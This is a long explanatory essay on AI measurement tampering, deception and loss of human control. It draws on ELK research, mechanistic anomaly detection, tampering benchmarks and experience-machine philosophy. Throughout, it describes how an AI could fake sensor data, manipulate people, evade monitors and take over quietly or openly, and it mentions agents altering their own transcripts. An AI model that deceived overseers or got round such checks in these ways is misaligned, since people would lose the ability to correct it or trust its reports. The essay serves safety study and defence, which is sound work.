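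1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m), if m is less than 1.

With m = 0.5 the liar needs two lies in total, and with m = 0.9 he needs ten. If m is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the lies may multiply until they cover every connected fact. The diamond probably has a low m, since a forged report and a few altered files might be enough. A false record of a factory's output probably has a much higher m, because it must agree with the records of suppliers, carriers and customers, which must also agree with one another.

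Many facts have too few consequences for any of this to happen. Yudkowsky grants that some lies are never discovered. A penny on Earth exerts a gravitational pull on the Moon, but nobody could tell from the Moon whether it landed heads or tails, because noise swamps the effect. An action therefore belongs to the reach only if someone could tell its two possible results apart. In his follow-up, *Dark Side Epistemology* (2008), he repeats a geologist's remark that most driveway pebbles come from beaches, so she couldn't tell a driveway pebble from a beach pebble. A lie about which kind a pebble was would need almost no support.

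Christiano and colleagues mention a similar case even for the diamond, in which a thief replaces its atoms one at a time with new carbon atoms over many years. They call this a borderline case of robbery, since the result is still a diamond.

Readers of Yudkowsky's essay objected that many lies succeed only because nobody checks them. Those lies could still be detected. One reader raised a harder case, in which an AI changes its own goals, comes to want to destroy humanity as a result, and denies it. He thought that people who couldn't inspect its code couldn't catch this lie until the AI acted on the goal. Such a lie affects almost nothing at first but could affect an enormous part of the world later, so early success in hiding it demonstrates very little control.

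A liar can also falsify the rule that connects facts instead of falsifying each fact. *Dark Side Epistemology* gives the example of creationists, who mostly misrepresent evolutionary theory because they would otherwise have to lie about almost every part of an organism to make it look designed. The AI might similarly convince the owner that gemmologists can't tell diamonds from fakes. He would then discount what any gemmologist told him, but he would also misjudge every other stone he bought. The false rule saves the AI work in the vault, but it takes more of the owner's choices from him than the missing diamond alone would.

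### Changes people have no concept for

An AI may not need to lie to hide some changes, because people have no concept for what has changed. Christiano and colleagues imagine tiny machines in Bob's brain that influence his behaviour in ways that look random. Alice asks him for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says 7. People expect no explanation beyond chance. Even if he said 7 because of the machines, Christiano and colleagues would accept "chance" as an AI's answer, because people already treat the detailed chemistry of neurons as noise.

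When Alice asks for the capital of France and Bob says Paris, people assume that he learned the answer and is reporting it. If a machine has replaced that part of his brain and produces the answer itself, that assumption is false. The machine must keep giving the answers that Bob would have given, or his friends will notice.

The machines that pick the number have an easier task. Suppose Bob's number decides which of ten villages gets a new clinic each month. The machines can make every number come up equally often and still choose which month each one comes up. A count of Bob's numbers would show nothing unusual, yet each pick gives the machines about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10) of choice. To find a pattern, people would have to compare the picks with the machines' goal, which they don't know.

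Steps 1 to 3 don't apply here in the same way. People have no beliefs about the machines that a check could contradict, so the AI has nothing to answer or block. The change can stay hidden without the AI defending it, so its staying hidden is no evidence that the AI has power. This may not last, because people acquire new concepts. If surgeons learned to recognise the machines, the AI would have to hide them from surgeons, much as it hides the empty pedestal from the owner.

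Before the machines arrived, people left Bob's number to chance, so they weren't steering it. But unlike chance, the machines favour a particular pattern of clinics. If enough decisions depend on picks like Bob's, the machines could steer much of the world without falsifying any readings.

### Subtle manipulation

A similar method could change what people want. Christiano and colleagues imagine a ten-second advertisement, chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips in the world. Five years after watching it, a man decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes himself to making them. He can examine every step of his reasoning and find nothing wrong.

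The man's choices still determine what he makes, so in a narrow sense he has control. But if the marketer had wanted staples, the man would now be making staples. This looks like a loss of control that the argument doesn't cover, because nobody has hidden the results of any check. Ordinary advertising does something similar more weakly, so it is hard to say when influence becomes loss of control.

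Christiano and colleagues don't expect the kind of ELK they study to detect such manipulation. An AI trained to answer questions that people already understand could say whether the people on camera were alive and safe, but it couldn't distinguish random noise from a clever plan that works for reasons people don't understand. They propose relying instead on such manipulation being rare unless somebody selects for it.

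Suppose the man could have watched any of 1,000 advertisements, all equally acceptable to him beforehand, and only one would have made him love paperclips. If the version of him who saw that one rates a world full of paperclips, the world gets 10 out of 10. If all 1,000 versions rate it and the others give it 0, it averages 0.01. An AI that tries to raise the actual man's rating has a reason to let him see that advertisement, but an AI that tries to raise the average has almost none. Christiano and colleagues also want the people who evaluate a possible future to be separate from the people living in it, so that an AI gains nothing by making the inhabitants easy to please.

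Christiano and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the proposal. The AI would have to say what people would have thought if they had seen something else, which may remain an open problem even if ELK is solved. An average can also be wrong. If 95 out of 100 possible mixtures of air slowly drove people mad without anyone noticing, averaging over all 100 would favour the conclusions of mad people. Christiano and colleagues would therefore give more weight to conditions like those in which humans evolved. They call the overall approach their best guess and say that much more work is needed to tell whether it is viable.

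### Takeover without deception

The Alignment Research Center's point that a successful robot rebellion could erase the evidence against it is the converse of the argument. (Christiano finds it hard to imagine a modern human rebellion doing the same.) In terms of reach, the two claims are:

- **The argument:** if an AI can keep a falsehood undetectable, it has power over the reach of that falsehood.
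- **The converse:** if an AI has power over everything, it can make any falsehood undetectable.

Permanently undetectable tampering and an AI takeover of the world can each happen without the other. An AI may hide the theft of a diamond forever while humans still control the rest of the world. It may also take over the world without deceiving anyone. Suppose, though, that an AI takes over in 100 of 1,000 possible futures, and that in 10 of those, and in no others, it permanently deceives people about what the world's factories are making. This deception would then always mean that a takeover had happened, but only a tenth of takeovers would involve it.

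The converse also needs a qualification. Erasing the recordings fools anyone who has only the recordings, but survivors of the rebellion could still see the takeover for themselves. To make it undetectable in the sense used here, the machines would have to control what the survivors see, or leave no survivors. If everyone is dead, nobody can make a probe, so every falsehood is trivially undetectable.

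An AI that takes over openly doesn't need to deceive people, because they are too weak to stop it even if they discover what it is doing.

Better sensors could make seizing control openly more attractive relative to hidden tampering. They give people more ways to discover a falsehood, which makes it harder to hide one permanently, but they don't by themselves make people better able to resist. The Alignment Research Center warns that repeatedly strengthening the sensors could produce AI systems that work well for a long time and then abruptly disempower humanity.

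## Whether people have lost control if their lives feel the same

Step 5 of the argument concerns a disempowerment that, unlike an abrupt one, people don't notice, because they go on working and voting just as before. Whether they have lost control depends on which of at least three meanings of "control" is used. People seldom need to separate these meanings, because in ordinary life someone who has control in one sense usually has it in the others.

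### Three things control can mean

Suppose a town has to decide what to do with an empty field, and most residents want a park. Their control over the field could consist in any of these:

- Satisfaction: the world turns out as people want. The field becomes a park.
- Responsiveness: the world would turn out differently if people, knowing the facts, wanted something else. If the residents came to prefer houses, the field would get houses.
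- Independence: nobody else has the power to overrule them. No landowner, general or AI could turn the field into a car park against their wishes.

A farmer who wants rain and gets it has satisfaction, but he doesn't control the weather. Residents whose landowner always does what they ask have responsiveness too, but only as long as he chooses to listen.

Let w stand for what people would want if they knew the facts, and F(w) for what then happens. Satisfaction requires F(w) to match w for the w people actually have. Responsiveness requires a match for every w that could reasonably be met. Independence requires that nobody else can replace F with a different rule.

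The condition about knowing the facts matters when somebody is deceiving people. Residents who see a fake park don't ask for a real one, because they think they already have it. Anyone who looked only at their requests would conclude that nothing was wrong.

### The kind master

Independence is the strictest of the three. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) discusses a form of it as an account of freedom and traces it to Roman thinking about slavery. A slave with an indulgent master may do whatever he likes all day, but on the Roman view he is still completely unfree because he needs the master's permission. Pettit calls subjection to this kind of power domination, and says that modern versions of the theory count any degree of domination as some loss of freedom.

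People disagree about why the slave is unfree. *Freedom and Actual Interference*, a paper on this debate, quotes the philosopher Ian Carter, who thinks dominated people are less free because they are more likely to suffer interference. On this view, a master who was certain never to interfere would not make the slave any less free.

For an AI, the two explanations rarely lead to different conclusions. An AI that serves people well but has a 1% chance each year of no longer doing so will probably stop serving them well within a century, so people are less free on Carter's view as well as on Pettit's. The views differ only if the AI is perfectly reliable, and people whom an AI is deceiving have no good way to find out whether it is.

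In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Simpson (2017) raises the more basic objection that nobody can have this kind of freedom. To avoid being dominated by the government, the people must be strong enough to resist it. But then they are also strong enough to dominate any one of their members. So either the government or everybody else dominates each citizen.

If Simpson is right, the residents never had complete independence to lose, but they could still lose some of what they had. For the town to overrule one resident, many people must agree and act together, usually where he can see them. He can plead with them, look for allies or move away. A hidden AI doesn't need anyone's agreement, and the people it overrules don't know there is anything to resist. Independence therefore makes more sense as a matter of degree. People have less of it the more easily and secretly somebody else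 could overrule them.

### Three AIs with the same power

If an AI can answer or block every check people might make, as steps 1 to 3 require, it could use this power in several ways.

A forger is an AI that fakes the reports and neglects the world. The field is a rubbish tip, but every survey and photograph shows a park, and the AI arranges what visitors see. The residents don't have satisfaction, because they don't get the park they want unless the field happens to turn into one by itself. They don't have responsiveness either, because the tip would be the same whatever they wanted.

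A secret steward is an AI that deceives people but runs the world as they would wish. The field really is a park. The residents believe their council chose this after a vote, but the AI threw the votes away and decided itself. One version of this AI has fixed aims that happen to match what people want today, so it would build a park even if they came to prefer houses. The other works out what people would want if they knew the facts, and does that.

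An illusionist keeps people content in a fabricated setting. The residents stroll through a simulated park, and if they vote for houses, simulated houses go up. Nothing they do affects the real field, just as the operator's commands in the covert attack changed his display but not what the tank did. The simulation gives a resident what he wants if he wants only to feel that he is in a park, but not if he wants a park on that field for the town's wildlife.

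| AI | Satisfaction | Responsiveness | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forger | No, except by luck | No | No |
| Secret steward with fixed aims | Yes, unless people mind the deception | No | No |
| Secret steward that follows people's informed wishes | Yes, unless people mind the deception | Yes, for as long as it continues to follow them | No |
| Illusionist | Only for people who want nothing beyond the experience | Only inside the setting | No |

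The argument needs control to mean independence, because people lack independence in every row. Step 5 then follows from the AI's power alone, whereas the other meanings also require a premise about how the AI uses that power. Independence also fits the part of the definition of lost control that says people "can no longer correct" what happens, because they couldn't do anything if the steward stopped caring about their wishes tomorrow.

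Many people would probably say that responsiveness is closer to what they mean by control. The argument also implies a loss of control in this sense if we add the premise that the AI doesn't follow people's informed wishes. A steward that did follow them would be an exception, but it would have to stop the deception if people who knew the facts would want it to stop. It could therefore keep its secret only among people who would, on reflection, rather not know. Some patients do ask their doctors not to tell them things, but it is hard to imagine a whole population feeling that way about who governs it.

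A drawback of resting the conclusion on independence is that it also applies to an honest AI with the same abilities, which could overrule people too. The tampering is evidence that the AI already had the power to overrule people, not the cause of their lost independence. People are still better off with the honest AI in one respect, since they know about its power and can try to limit it while the AI still lets them.

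### Control that nobody misses

A critic could accept every verdict in the table and still argue that the loss of control doesn't matter. Losing a power matters, he might say, only if somebody ends up worse off, and in the quiet case nobody ever feels worse off. If the residents would never have changed their minds about the park, then on his view they lost nothing of value when they lost the ability to change the park.

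This is the most serious objection to the argument, and it relies on a mental state theory of well-being. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, such theories hold that nothing can be good or bad for us unless it affects our consciousness. The best-known is hedonism, which says that only pleasure and pain matter to well-being.

The philosopher Robert Nozick devised the experience machine as an objection to such theories in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). You float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, and the machine gives you any experience you like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. While you are in it, you think it is really happening. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in, and took this as a sign that something besides experience matters to them. He thought one reason, which bears directly on control,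 was that people want to do certain things and not only have the experience of doing them.

Most people say they would refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) put the scenario to 79 first-year students, and 66 (84%) preferred reality. But they may have had reasons other than valuing reality. Some worried that the machine would break down, and others said they had responsibilities to other people, although Nozick asks readers to set such things aside.

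De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, suspected that people simply prefer the life they are used to, and reversed the offer. In his version, a stranger tells you that your whole life so far has been a computer program and asks whether you want to be unplugged. According to the Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% of students who were told nothing about their real lives chose reality, compared with 13% of those told they were in a maximum security prison and 50% of those told they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

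The prison result shows little, because people who value reality may not value it enough to go to prison for it. The Monaco result is more interesting, because half the students turned down a life that was both real and luxurious. But no group had more than about 24 students, so the difference between 54% and 50% could be a single student. In another version, which warned students that life outside was nothing like the life they knew, 59% chose to stay in the machine.

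Reversing the offer also reverses the bias, because the machine is now the familiar option. Weijers tried to remove the bias with a story about a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his best experiences were in the machine, and he must now choose one for good. About 55% of students said that the machine would be best for him, compared with 16% who would enter Nozick's machine themselves. In *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) attributes 16 points of this difference of about 40 percentage points to removing distracting details, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to making neither option more familiar to the stranger.

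Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, noticed that Boris's machine offered far more pleasure than his real life, so somebody who valued both pleasure and reality could reasonably choose the machine. Rowland therefore told 81 people recruited online that Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of them (90%) chose reality for him. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the study is badly flawed because participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland also asked participants to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said that the choice made no difference.

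A bigger limitation is that when two lives are equally pleasant, even the slightest preference for reality settles the choice. Rowland's result therefore suggests that people give reality some weight, but not how much. *Experience machines, conflicting intuitions* argues that people's answers throughout this literature are calculations about trade-offs rather than judgments about what is valuable.

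People may value reality partly because of the other people in it. The philosopher Basil Smith objected to de Brigard that leaving a machine means losing the people and places one knows, and that wanting to keep them is no bias. Newer results fit this objection. Weijers found that 42% of 140 Americans thought it best for themselves to enter a machine that would simulate their friends and family. Another 101 people were told that all their friends and family had already entered machines of their own, and 68% of this group said they would enter. Reality seems much less attractive to people once their friends and family have left it. This counts against the illusionist if it puts each person in a separate setting with simulated friends, but less so if it keeps everybody together in one setting.

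A study that didn't involve a machine gives the critic more support. Kneer and Haybron (2024), in *Happiness and well-being*, examined what ordinary people mean by terms such as "happy" and "good life". According to the summary in *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, by Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues, some of the experiments described a cheerful man who doesn't know that his family and friends despise him. People rated his life before and after learning of the deception. Their ratings depended mostly on how he felt, although the facts he didn't know affected ratings of whether he was "doing well" or had a "good life" more than ratings of whether he was "happy".

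Hardly any of this tests the value of control. Respondents were judging what would be best for one person, and Weijers and Rowland told them to ignore the effects on family, friends and society. That leaves out much of what people use control for. In most versions, somebody chooses between the machine and reality knowing what both are, whereas neither the steward nor the illusionist asks anyone.

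A change in wording between two of Weijers's surveys comes closest to testing whether people care about making real decisions. In the earlier survey, people in the machine "still made autonomous decisions", and 75 of 124 students (60%) chose the machine for Boris. In the later survey, people in the machine only felt as if they made such decisions, and about 55% chose it. The groups were different and the gap is small enough to be chance, but the result gives no sign that people care a great deal about losing real decisions.

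The surveys therefore give reason to doubt that people value only experience, but they don't show that a contented person loses much by being deceived. A defender of step 5 needs a reason that doesn't depend on the contented person's well-being.

### If the simulated park is a real park

In *Reality+* (2022), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that a simulated world is real, not an illusion. Its objects are patterns of bits in a computer, and they affect one another and the people who interact with them. On his view, someone who has always lived in such a world is mostly right about it. If he believes there is a tree in front of him, there is one, and trees in his world are made of bits. Chalmers also thinks people can live good lives in a simulation.

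If he is right, the illusionist's residents do have a park, and when they vote for houses they get houses. This helps the critic a good deal, because he can now say that a fabricated life is real and no longer has to claim that it is as good as a real one.

But the computer must be somewhere. It uses electricity and needs repairs, and somebody could switch it off or put its power station to another use. The residents don't know about any of this, so they can't vote on it, and they can't decide what happens to the old field or to anyone still living outside. Even if Chalmers is entirely right about what a simulated park is, that doesn't settle who controls the world in which the computer runs.

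His claim also fits people born in the simulation better than people whom the AI moved there in middle age. Those who were moved learned the word "park" from parks outside the simulation, and they mistakenly believe that those particular parks are still there.

### Leaving the question open for wiser people

Christiano and colleagues give a reason to keep control that applies even to contented people. They want AI systems to keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, so that their future selves can answer the hard questions about what they want. They don't expect anyone to tell an AI now what a good future would be.

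Their report sketches how this might work. A person judges only matters he can understand, such as how the next 24 hours would go for different possible versions of himself. He might prefer a version who gets fed to one who misses a meal. Of all the possible people he could hand the decision to, he picks the one he trusts most, who picks another, and so on. The AI then chooses the action it predicts the last person in the chain would like best. It doesn't need to know in detail what distant people will want. It mainly has to keep everyone safe, gain influence that could serve many purposes, and hold that influence for them until they have made up their minds.

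We can put a value on waiting to decide. Suppose, with invented figures, that the world can go one of two ways, one worth 100 and the other worth nothing. People today would pick the better one 60% of the time, and their great-grandchildren would pick it 90% of the time. Deciding now is therefore worth 60 on average, and waiting is worth 90. An AI that secretly and permanently settles the matter according to today's preference lowers the expected value by 30, even though nobody alive today is any less content.

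The residents the critic asks about, who never changed their minds, lost nothing they would have used. But the town did not belong only to them, and somebody born there fifty years later might have had a better idea for the field.

If an AI were a better judge than the great-grandchildren, and picked the better future 95% of the time, people would do best to let it decide. Christiano and colleagues allow for this, since a person in the chain may compare a machine with the alternatives and choose to hand it the decision. But if an AI fakes the evidence, nobody can check that it is right 95% of the time, and nobody could take the decision back if the true figure were 50%.

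The chain can also go wrong without deception. Christiano and colleagues say that small mistakes at each handover could send it in the wrong direction, and they aren't sure that it leads to a good outcome. They point out that people already depend on such a chain, because today's choices shape the person who will choose tomorrow. The chain is much less likely to correct itself against an illusionist, because every later person reasons from evidence that the AI invented.

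If the illusionist gives everyone as much pleasure as they can feel, forever, a committed hedonist can still say that the great-grandchildren have nothing to gain from deciding. The arithmetic doesn't refute this, because he denies that the better future is worth more than the one they have. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that it is irrational to be completely certain of hedonism. Even someone who gives it a 90% chance of being true would be risking the future on it, and people who later found a flaw in the theory could never reverse that choice.

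### When an AI would keep people comfortable

The examples of the contented owner and the contented town both depend on the AI working to keep people content, but an AI that tampers with measurements may have no reason to do that.

Cameras record behaviour, not feelings, so none of the fakes that Christiano and colleagues imagine requires anyone to be happy, and a moving picture would work even if nobody were left alive. Deceiving the record therefore doesn't require deceiving people. An AI that cares only about its scores has to satisfy or fool people while they can still correct those scores. Once it holds the data centre by force, as the machines do at the end of Christiano's story, people's experience no longer affects its scores, and keeping that experience pleasant uses resources.

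Quiet disempowerment therefore requires a further assumption about what the AI wants or lacks. The AI might value human contentment for its own sake, perhaps because its training rewarded it for satisfying people and it came to care about their satisfaction itself. It might need ratings from living people because another system prevents it from forging them. Or it might keep people calm while it grows stronger because it is still too weak to survive discovery.

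These assumptions lead to different futures. An AI that wants contented people could keep them comfortable indefinitely, though it might as readily use drugs as a convincing world. One that depends on their ratings would look after them only as long as it couldn't forge the ratings, and meanwhile it would care about what they reported, which is not always what they felt. An AI that is playing for time would drop the pretence once it had nothing to fear. In the last two cases, quiet disempowerment could therefore last for years but would not reliably be permanent.

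None of this weakens the inference that people lose their independence if tampering is undetectable. But the example of the contented town is more useful for testing what control means than for predicting what would happen, because an AI with that much power could do many other things, most of them worse for the residents.

### Losing influence without deception

People can also lose control while knowing exactly what is happening, as Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people. Firms needed workers and customers, states needed taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people took them up. As AI systems take over these roles, institutions need people less and so face less pressure to look after human interests.

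A government that raises most of its money from taxes on automated companies, for example, can ignore its citizens more easily than one that depends on taxing their wages. When people lose influence in one area, they become more likely to lose it in another. Companies that no longer need many workers may use their wealth to influence the law, which may then make it harder for people to recover their position in the economy. Kulveit and colleagues think this could lead to a permanent loss of human influence even if AI improves only gradually and no AI tries to seize power.

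In the town, this might begin with a company that wants the field for a data centre. The residents still want a park. The council listens to them, but the data centre would bring in more revenue than all the residents combined, and neighbouring towns are competing for it. Nobody fakes a report or blocks an inspection. The council approves the data centre at a public meeting, and the local newspaper prints the plans.

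People's satisfaction with other parts of life may last for a long time during this process, for instance if automated companies make most goods cheaper. Responsiveness declines, because what the residents want has less and less effect on what happens. Yet perhaps no single person or machine can overrule them, since the council and the company are both acting under competitive pressure. The secret steward that follows people's informed wishes is the reverse case, because the world still responds to people but the steward could overrule them at any time.

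Better sensors and truthful AIs would expose the steward. They would do much less for the residents who lost the field to the data centre, because those residents already knew what would happen to it.

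## Finding the tampering while it can still be found

Better sensors and truthful AIs help most early on and against an AI that relies on deception. If an AI needs great power to hide a lasting fact forever, people can still expose tampering by an AI that lacks that power. The practical task is to expose the tampering before the AI gains that power.

People may fail to find tampering even when it is detectable. If they have a 10% chance of finding it each year, and the AI needs five years to gain the power it lacks, the probability of finding it in time is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Delaying the AI by another five years raises this probability to 65%. With a yearly chance of 50%, it would be 97% even without the delay.

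### Sensors that are hard to fool

If the SmartVault's sensors are hard enough to fool, the AI will choose the honest defence even though it still selects only for good footage. But adding sensors helps only if the AI has to fool each one separately. If it has an 80% chance of faking any one camera, it has a 33% chance of faking five independent ones. If all five cameras send their footage to one computer, and the AI has an 80% chance of taking over that computer, the extra four cameras add no protection.

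People also have some advantages as defenders. The Alignment Research Center points out that they can use AI to build sensors and look for weaknesses. They only need to judge whether a particular record might be the result of tampering, which doesn't require a sensor that reliably detects a rebellion, and they can reject a plan on slight suspicion. Many of the most worrying plans involve building a separate machine to do the tampering, and people can watch for that step.

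Cryptography makes some fakes harder to produce. The diamond could contain a tiny tag that holds a secret number. A laser keeps sending the tag new random challenges, and the camera records the tag flashing replies that only something with the secret could compute. As with secret test signals, replaying old footage fails. A thief with a fake stone would have to extract the secret, or relay each challenge to the stolen tag and send back its reply.

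Relaying a reply from a stolen diamond's tag adds only a short delay. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so a system that allows a millisecond for each reply could accept one from a tag 150 km away. With a limit of one microsecond, the tag must be within 150 metres. Even then, the system locates only the tag, so a thief who can cut it out intact can leave it behind and take the diamond. There is also no obvious thing to tag to confirm that people are safe and free.

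Surprise inspections are cruder but work for more things. If the owner opens the vault every 1 January, the AI only needs to have the diamond back for that day, much as Volkswagen's cars only needed to be clean during the official test. The owner could instead roll a twenty-sided die each morning and visit if it shows a 1. A theft would then have a 95% chance of going unnoticed on any given day, but only about a 5% chance of going unnoticed for two months. This works only if the AI can't predict the die, control the door or leave a convincing fake.

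### Sensors that people keep from the AI

People could also hide some of their sensors from the AI. In one proposal that the Alignment Research Center discusses, the AI learns to predict what the cameras will show, while people keep a second set of sensors, such as microphones and seismographs, out of its training. People check both sets before judging what happened, because a thief who fools the cameras may still cause vibrations that the seismographs record.

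Christiano's counterexample is an AI that works out what the other sensors are. It might notice them in the room, or infer from people's past behaviour where people would put one. It can then predict what all the sensors will show and what a person would conclude from them. It doesn't need to be sure that a sensor exists, because it can allow for a microphone that might be there in the same way as one it knows about.

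The same uncertainty helps people against a weaker AI. If the AI thinks there is a 30% chance of a microphone under the floor, it must find a way to steal the diamond silently or accept the risk of being heard. The owner gains some protection even if he never bought a microphone.

Another proposal is to install sensors at random, train a model to predict each sensor's reading from its description, and then ask what many imaginary sensors would have shown. But every description in training belonged to a real sensor, so an AI that knows there is no seismograph in the vault may conclude that somebody entered a false description, and predict whatever would appear in the data in that case. Or it may reason that if the seismograph had existed, the thief would have found it and tampered with it too, and so predict the faked reading.

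People might also recognise hidden tampering by its resemblance to clumsy tampering. An AI that fakes a camera picture has to specify the picture somehow, and a slightly different plan might make the camera show something impossible, such as two diamonds where there was one. If people find such a plan close to the one the AI proposes, they have good reason to reject the AI's plan.

This fails if small changes ruin the whole plan. Christiano imagines an AI that begins by fitting itself with a device that checks a mathematical fingerprint of its next 50,000 actions and cuts its power if any of them changes. Every slightly different plan then ends with a disabled AI and no visible tampering. In his more realistic case, the environment is so chaotic that a change at step 17 alters which actions are possible at step 140.

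### Asking the AI what happened

Another approach is eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), in which people train the AI to answer questions about what it knows. Christiano and colleagues call the part that gives the answers the "reporter". They worry that training might produce a "human simulator", a reporter that gives the answer a person would believe after seeing the evidence, instead of one that gives the true answer.

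| What happens | What people believe | Truthful reporter: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays and the camera works | It is there | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it and the camera works | It is gone | No | No |
| A thief takes it and covers the lens with a picture | It is there | No | Yes |

Training on cases where the camera works can't separate the human simulator from the truthful reporter, because both give the same answers. Including cases with the picture makes the problem worse if people don't recognise them, because people will then mark "yes" as correct. If such cases make up 10% of the training data, the human simulator scores 100% and the truthful reporter scores 90%.

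*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves versions of both results. It uses causal influence diagrams, which are graphs whose nodes represent facts about the world, the AI's decisions and its reward, and whose arrows show what affects what. In the vault, an arrow would run from the diamond to the camera, and arrows would run from the camera to the AI's answer and to the person who marks it. No arrow runs directly from the diamond to the reward, because the person can see the diamond only through the camera.

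Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if the AI considers it the most probable one. A football referee who relies on a mistaken linesman may honestly give a wrong decision. But they show that if an AI is capable enough and has enough information to work out the answer, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. Rewarding correct answers would then reward honesty, provided that whoever marks the answers knows which are correct.

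Their two main results concern what happens when the markers are fallible:

- If the markers make mistakes that the AI can learn to predict, every sufficiently capable AI ends up giving the answers they would believe.
- If the markers make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce such an AI, as long as the training method is indifferent between all the AIs that do equally well in training.

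The first result holds only if the mistakes are predictable. If people mark a random 10% of answers wrongly, the AI can't predict which ones, so answering honestly may still be its best policy. A picture that fools people every time causes mistakes the AI can predict.

Both results assume that the AI and the people divide the world into the same variables and that every question is about the value of one of them. They therefore don't cover an AI that has no concept matching "diamond". The first result also assumes that the AI's answers affect nothing except its reward, which is a better fit for an AI that reports the weather than for one that operates a vault.

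The second result doesn't need that assumption, but it still assumes that training is indifferent between solutions that score equally well. Real training methods usually favour some of these solutions over others, though nobody has shown that they favour honest ones. The theorem therefore establishes that good marks can't guarantee honesty, which is less than the paper's title suggests. It doesn't rule out a method that also examines what happens inside the AI, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using such methods to give feedback.

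### Whether the readings look good for the usual reason

One way to use the inside of the AI is mechanistic anomaly detection, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. People start with cases where they know nobody tampered with anything, and look for an explanation of why the AI's predictor shows a diamond. When the AI proposes a new plan, they check whether the same explanation accounts for the diamond in the predicted footage.

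The usual explanation might be that light bounces off a stable arrangement of atoms into the camera. If a thief swaps the stone for a fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same but the explanation fails, even if the fake is a perfect copy, because the arrangement was not stable. This method could therefore detect a swap that no test of the stone would reveal, but only if the predictor models the swap.

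An unusual plan doesn't have to raise an alarm. If the AI defends the vault with a machine that nobody has seen before, the diamond can still appear on camera for the ordinary reason, which is that it is still in the vault. Ordinary anomaly detection flags strange inputs, whereas ARC wants to flag inputs that make the predictor reach a familiar answer in an unfamiliar way.

Nobody has a satisfactory definition of "explanation" for this purpose. Proof is too strict a standard, since a detailed simulation of physics doesn't contain a rule that diamonds stay where they are. ARC has been trying to formalise a weaker kind of reasoning that later evidence can overturn. Even with a definition, people would have to find the explanations inside a large model, and ARC thinks there is a good chance that this is impossible.

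Raising an alarm may also not be enough. People can shut the AI down and retrain it on the case that caused the alarm, but only if they can manage without it in the meantime and can work out what it should have done.

### Experiments on detecting tampering

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) ran an early experimental test in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. They built four text datasets, each with several measurements of whether some outcome had occurred. They counted an example as tampering, or a "fake positive", if every measurement was positive but the outcome had not occurred. A detector had to distinguish fake positives from real ones without training on any labelled fakes.

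| Collection | What a fake positive looks like | How the detectors did |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A short program removes the diamond but makes checks of shine, hardness and name come out right | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story misses its profit target and fools the auditor | Three methods beat the baselines, and a fourth did badly |
| Text properties | A rewritten text has the expected features, though the condition that should produce them is false | Two methods beat the baselines |
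| Function correctness | A program passes all its tests but is wrong | The baselines did better than the special methods |

The detectors could use a trusted set of easy examples, where the measurements always matched the truth, and an untrusted set where they sometimes didn't. Each simple baseline was a model trained to predict the measurements on one or both sets, in the hope that it would give real positives higher scores than fake ones.

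The method that did best on the stories used the untrusted examples in which the measurements disagreed. If one camera shows a diamond and another shows an empty pedestal, somebody has probably tampered with the measurements. Roger and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell such examples from trusted ones. They hoped it would also recognise tampering that had succeeded completely. The method relies on failed attempts, which presumably become rarer as AIs get better at tampering, so people can learn the most from them early.

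To see how much room for improvement remained, Roger and colleagues also trained probes on the true answers. On the diamond collection, they describe four of the other methods as close to these probes in a summary table, but write in the main text that none was. On the stories, the probe trained on the true answers was nearly perfect, and no other method came near it.

The test was also easier than the real problem in some ways. The models had at most seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The researchers supplied the tampering themselves, so no AI was trying to evade the detectors. In the ExploitGym incident of July 2026, by contrast, agents tried to alter their own transcripts without anyone asking them to.

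Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, train several classifiers that agree on the trusted examples, then push them to disagree on the new examples where they already differ most. In the vault, one classifier might learn to detect whether the diamond is there, and another whether the measurements look good. They report competitive results on the 2023 benchmark without using the untrusted measurements, but this doesn't show that they closed the gap.

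People still have to choose between the classifiers, and for that they need a few cases where they know the truth. Surprise inspections could supply these. If one classifier is right and the other matches what the cameras show, a single visit to a vault they disagree about would show which is which. The method also needs an estimate of how often the classifiers should disagree. In tests on images and text, it did poorly when this estimate was too high, which could be a problem if tampering is rare. However, Daniels and colleagues offer a way to infer the rate.

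Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested the anomaly approach on different data. They trained language models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name like Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name like Bob. They then trained detectors on each model's normal internal activity, using only easy Alice questions, and tested whether the detectors could spot Bob-type cases among harder questions with new names.

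The score for such a detector is the chance that it ranks a random anomalous case as stranger than a random normal one, so random guessing scores 0.5. Detectors that had also seen the unlabelled test questions averaged between 0.78 and 0.94, depending on the model and the method. But for one of the two models, every average on tasks other than arithmetic was below 0.8, and many were close to 0.5. No detector worked on all models and tasks.

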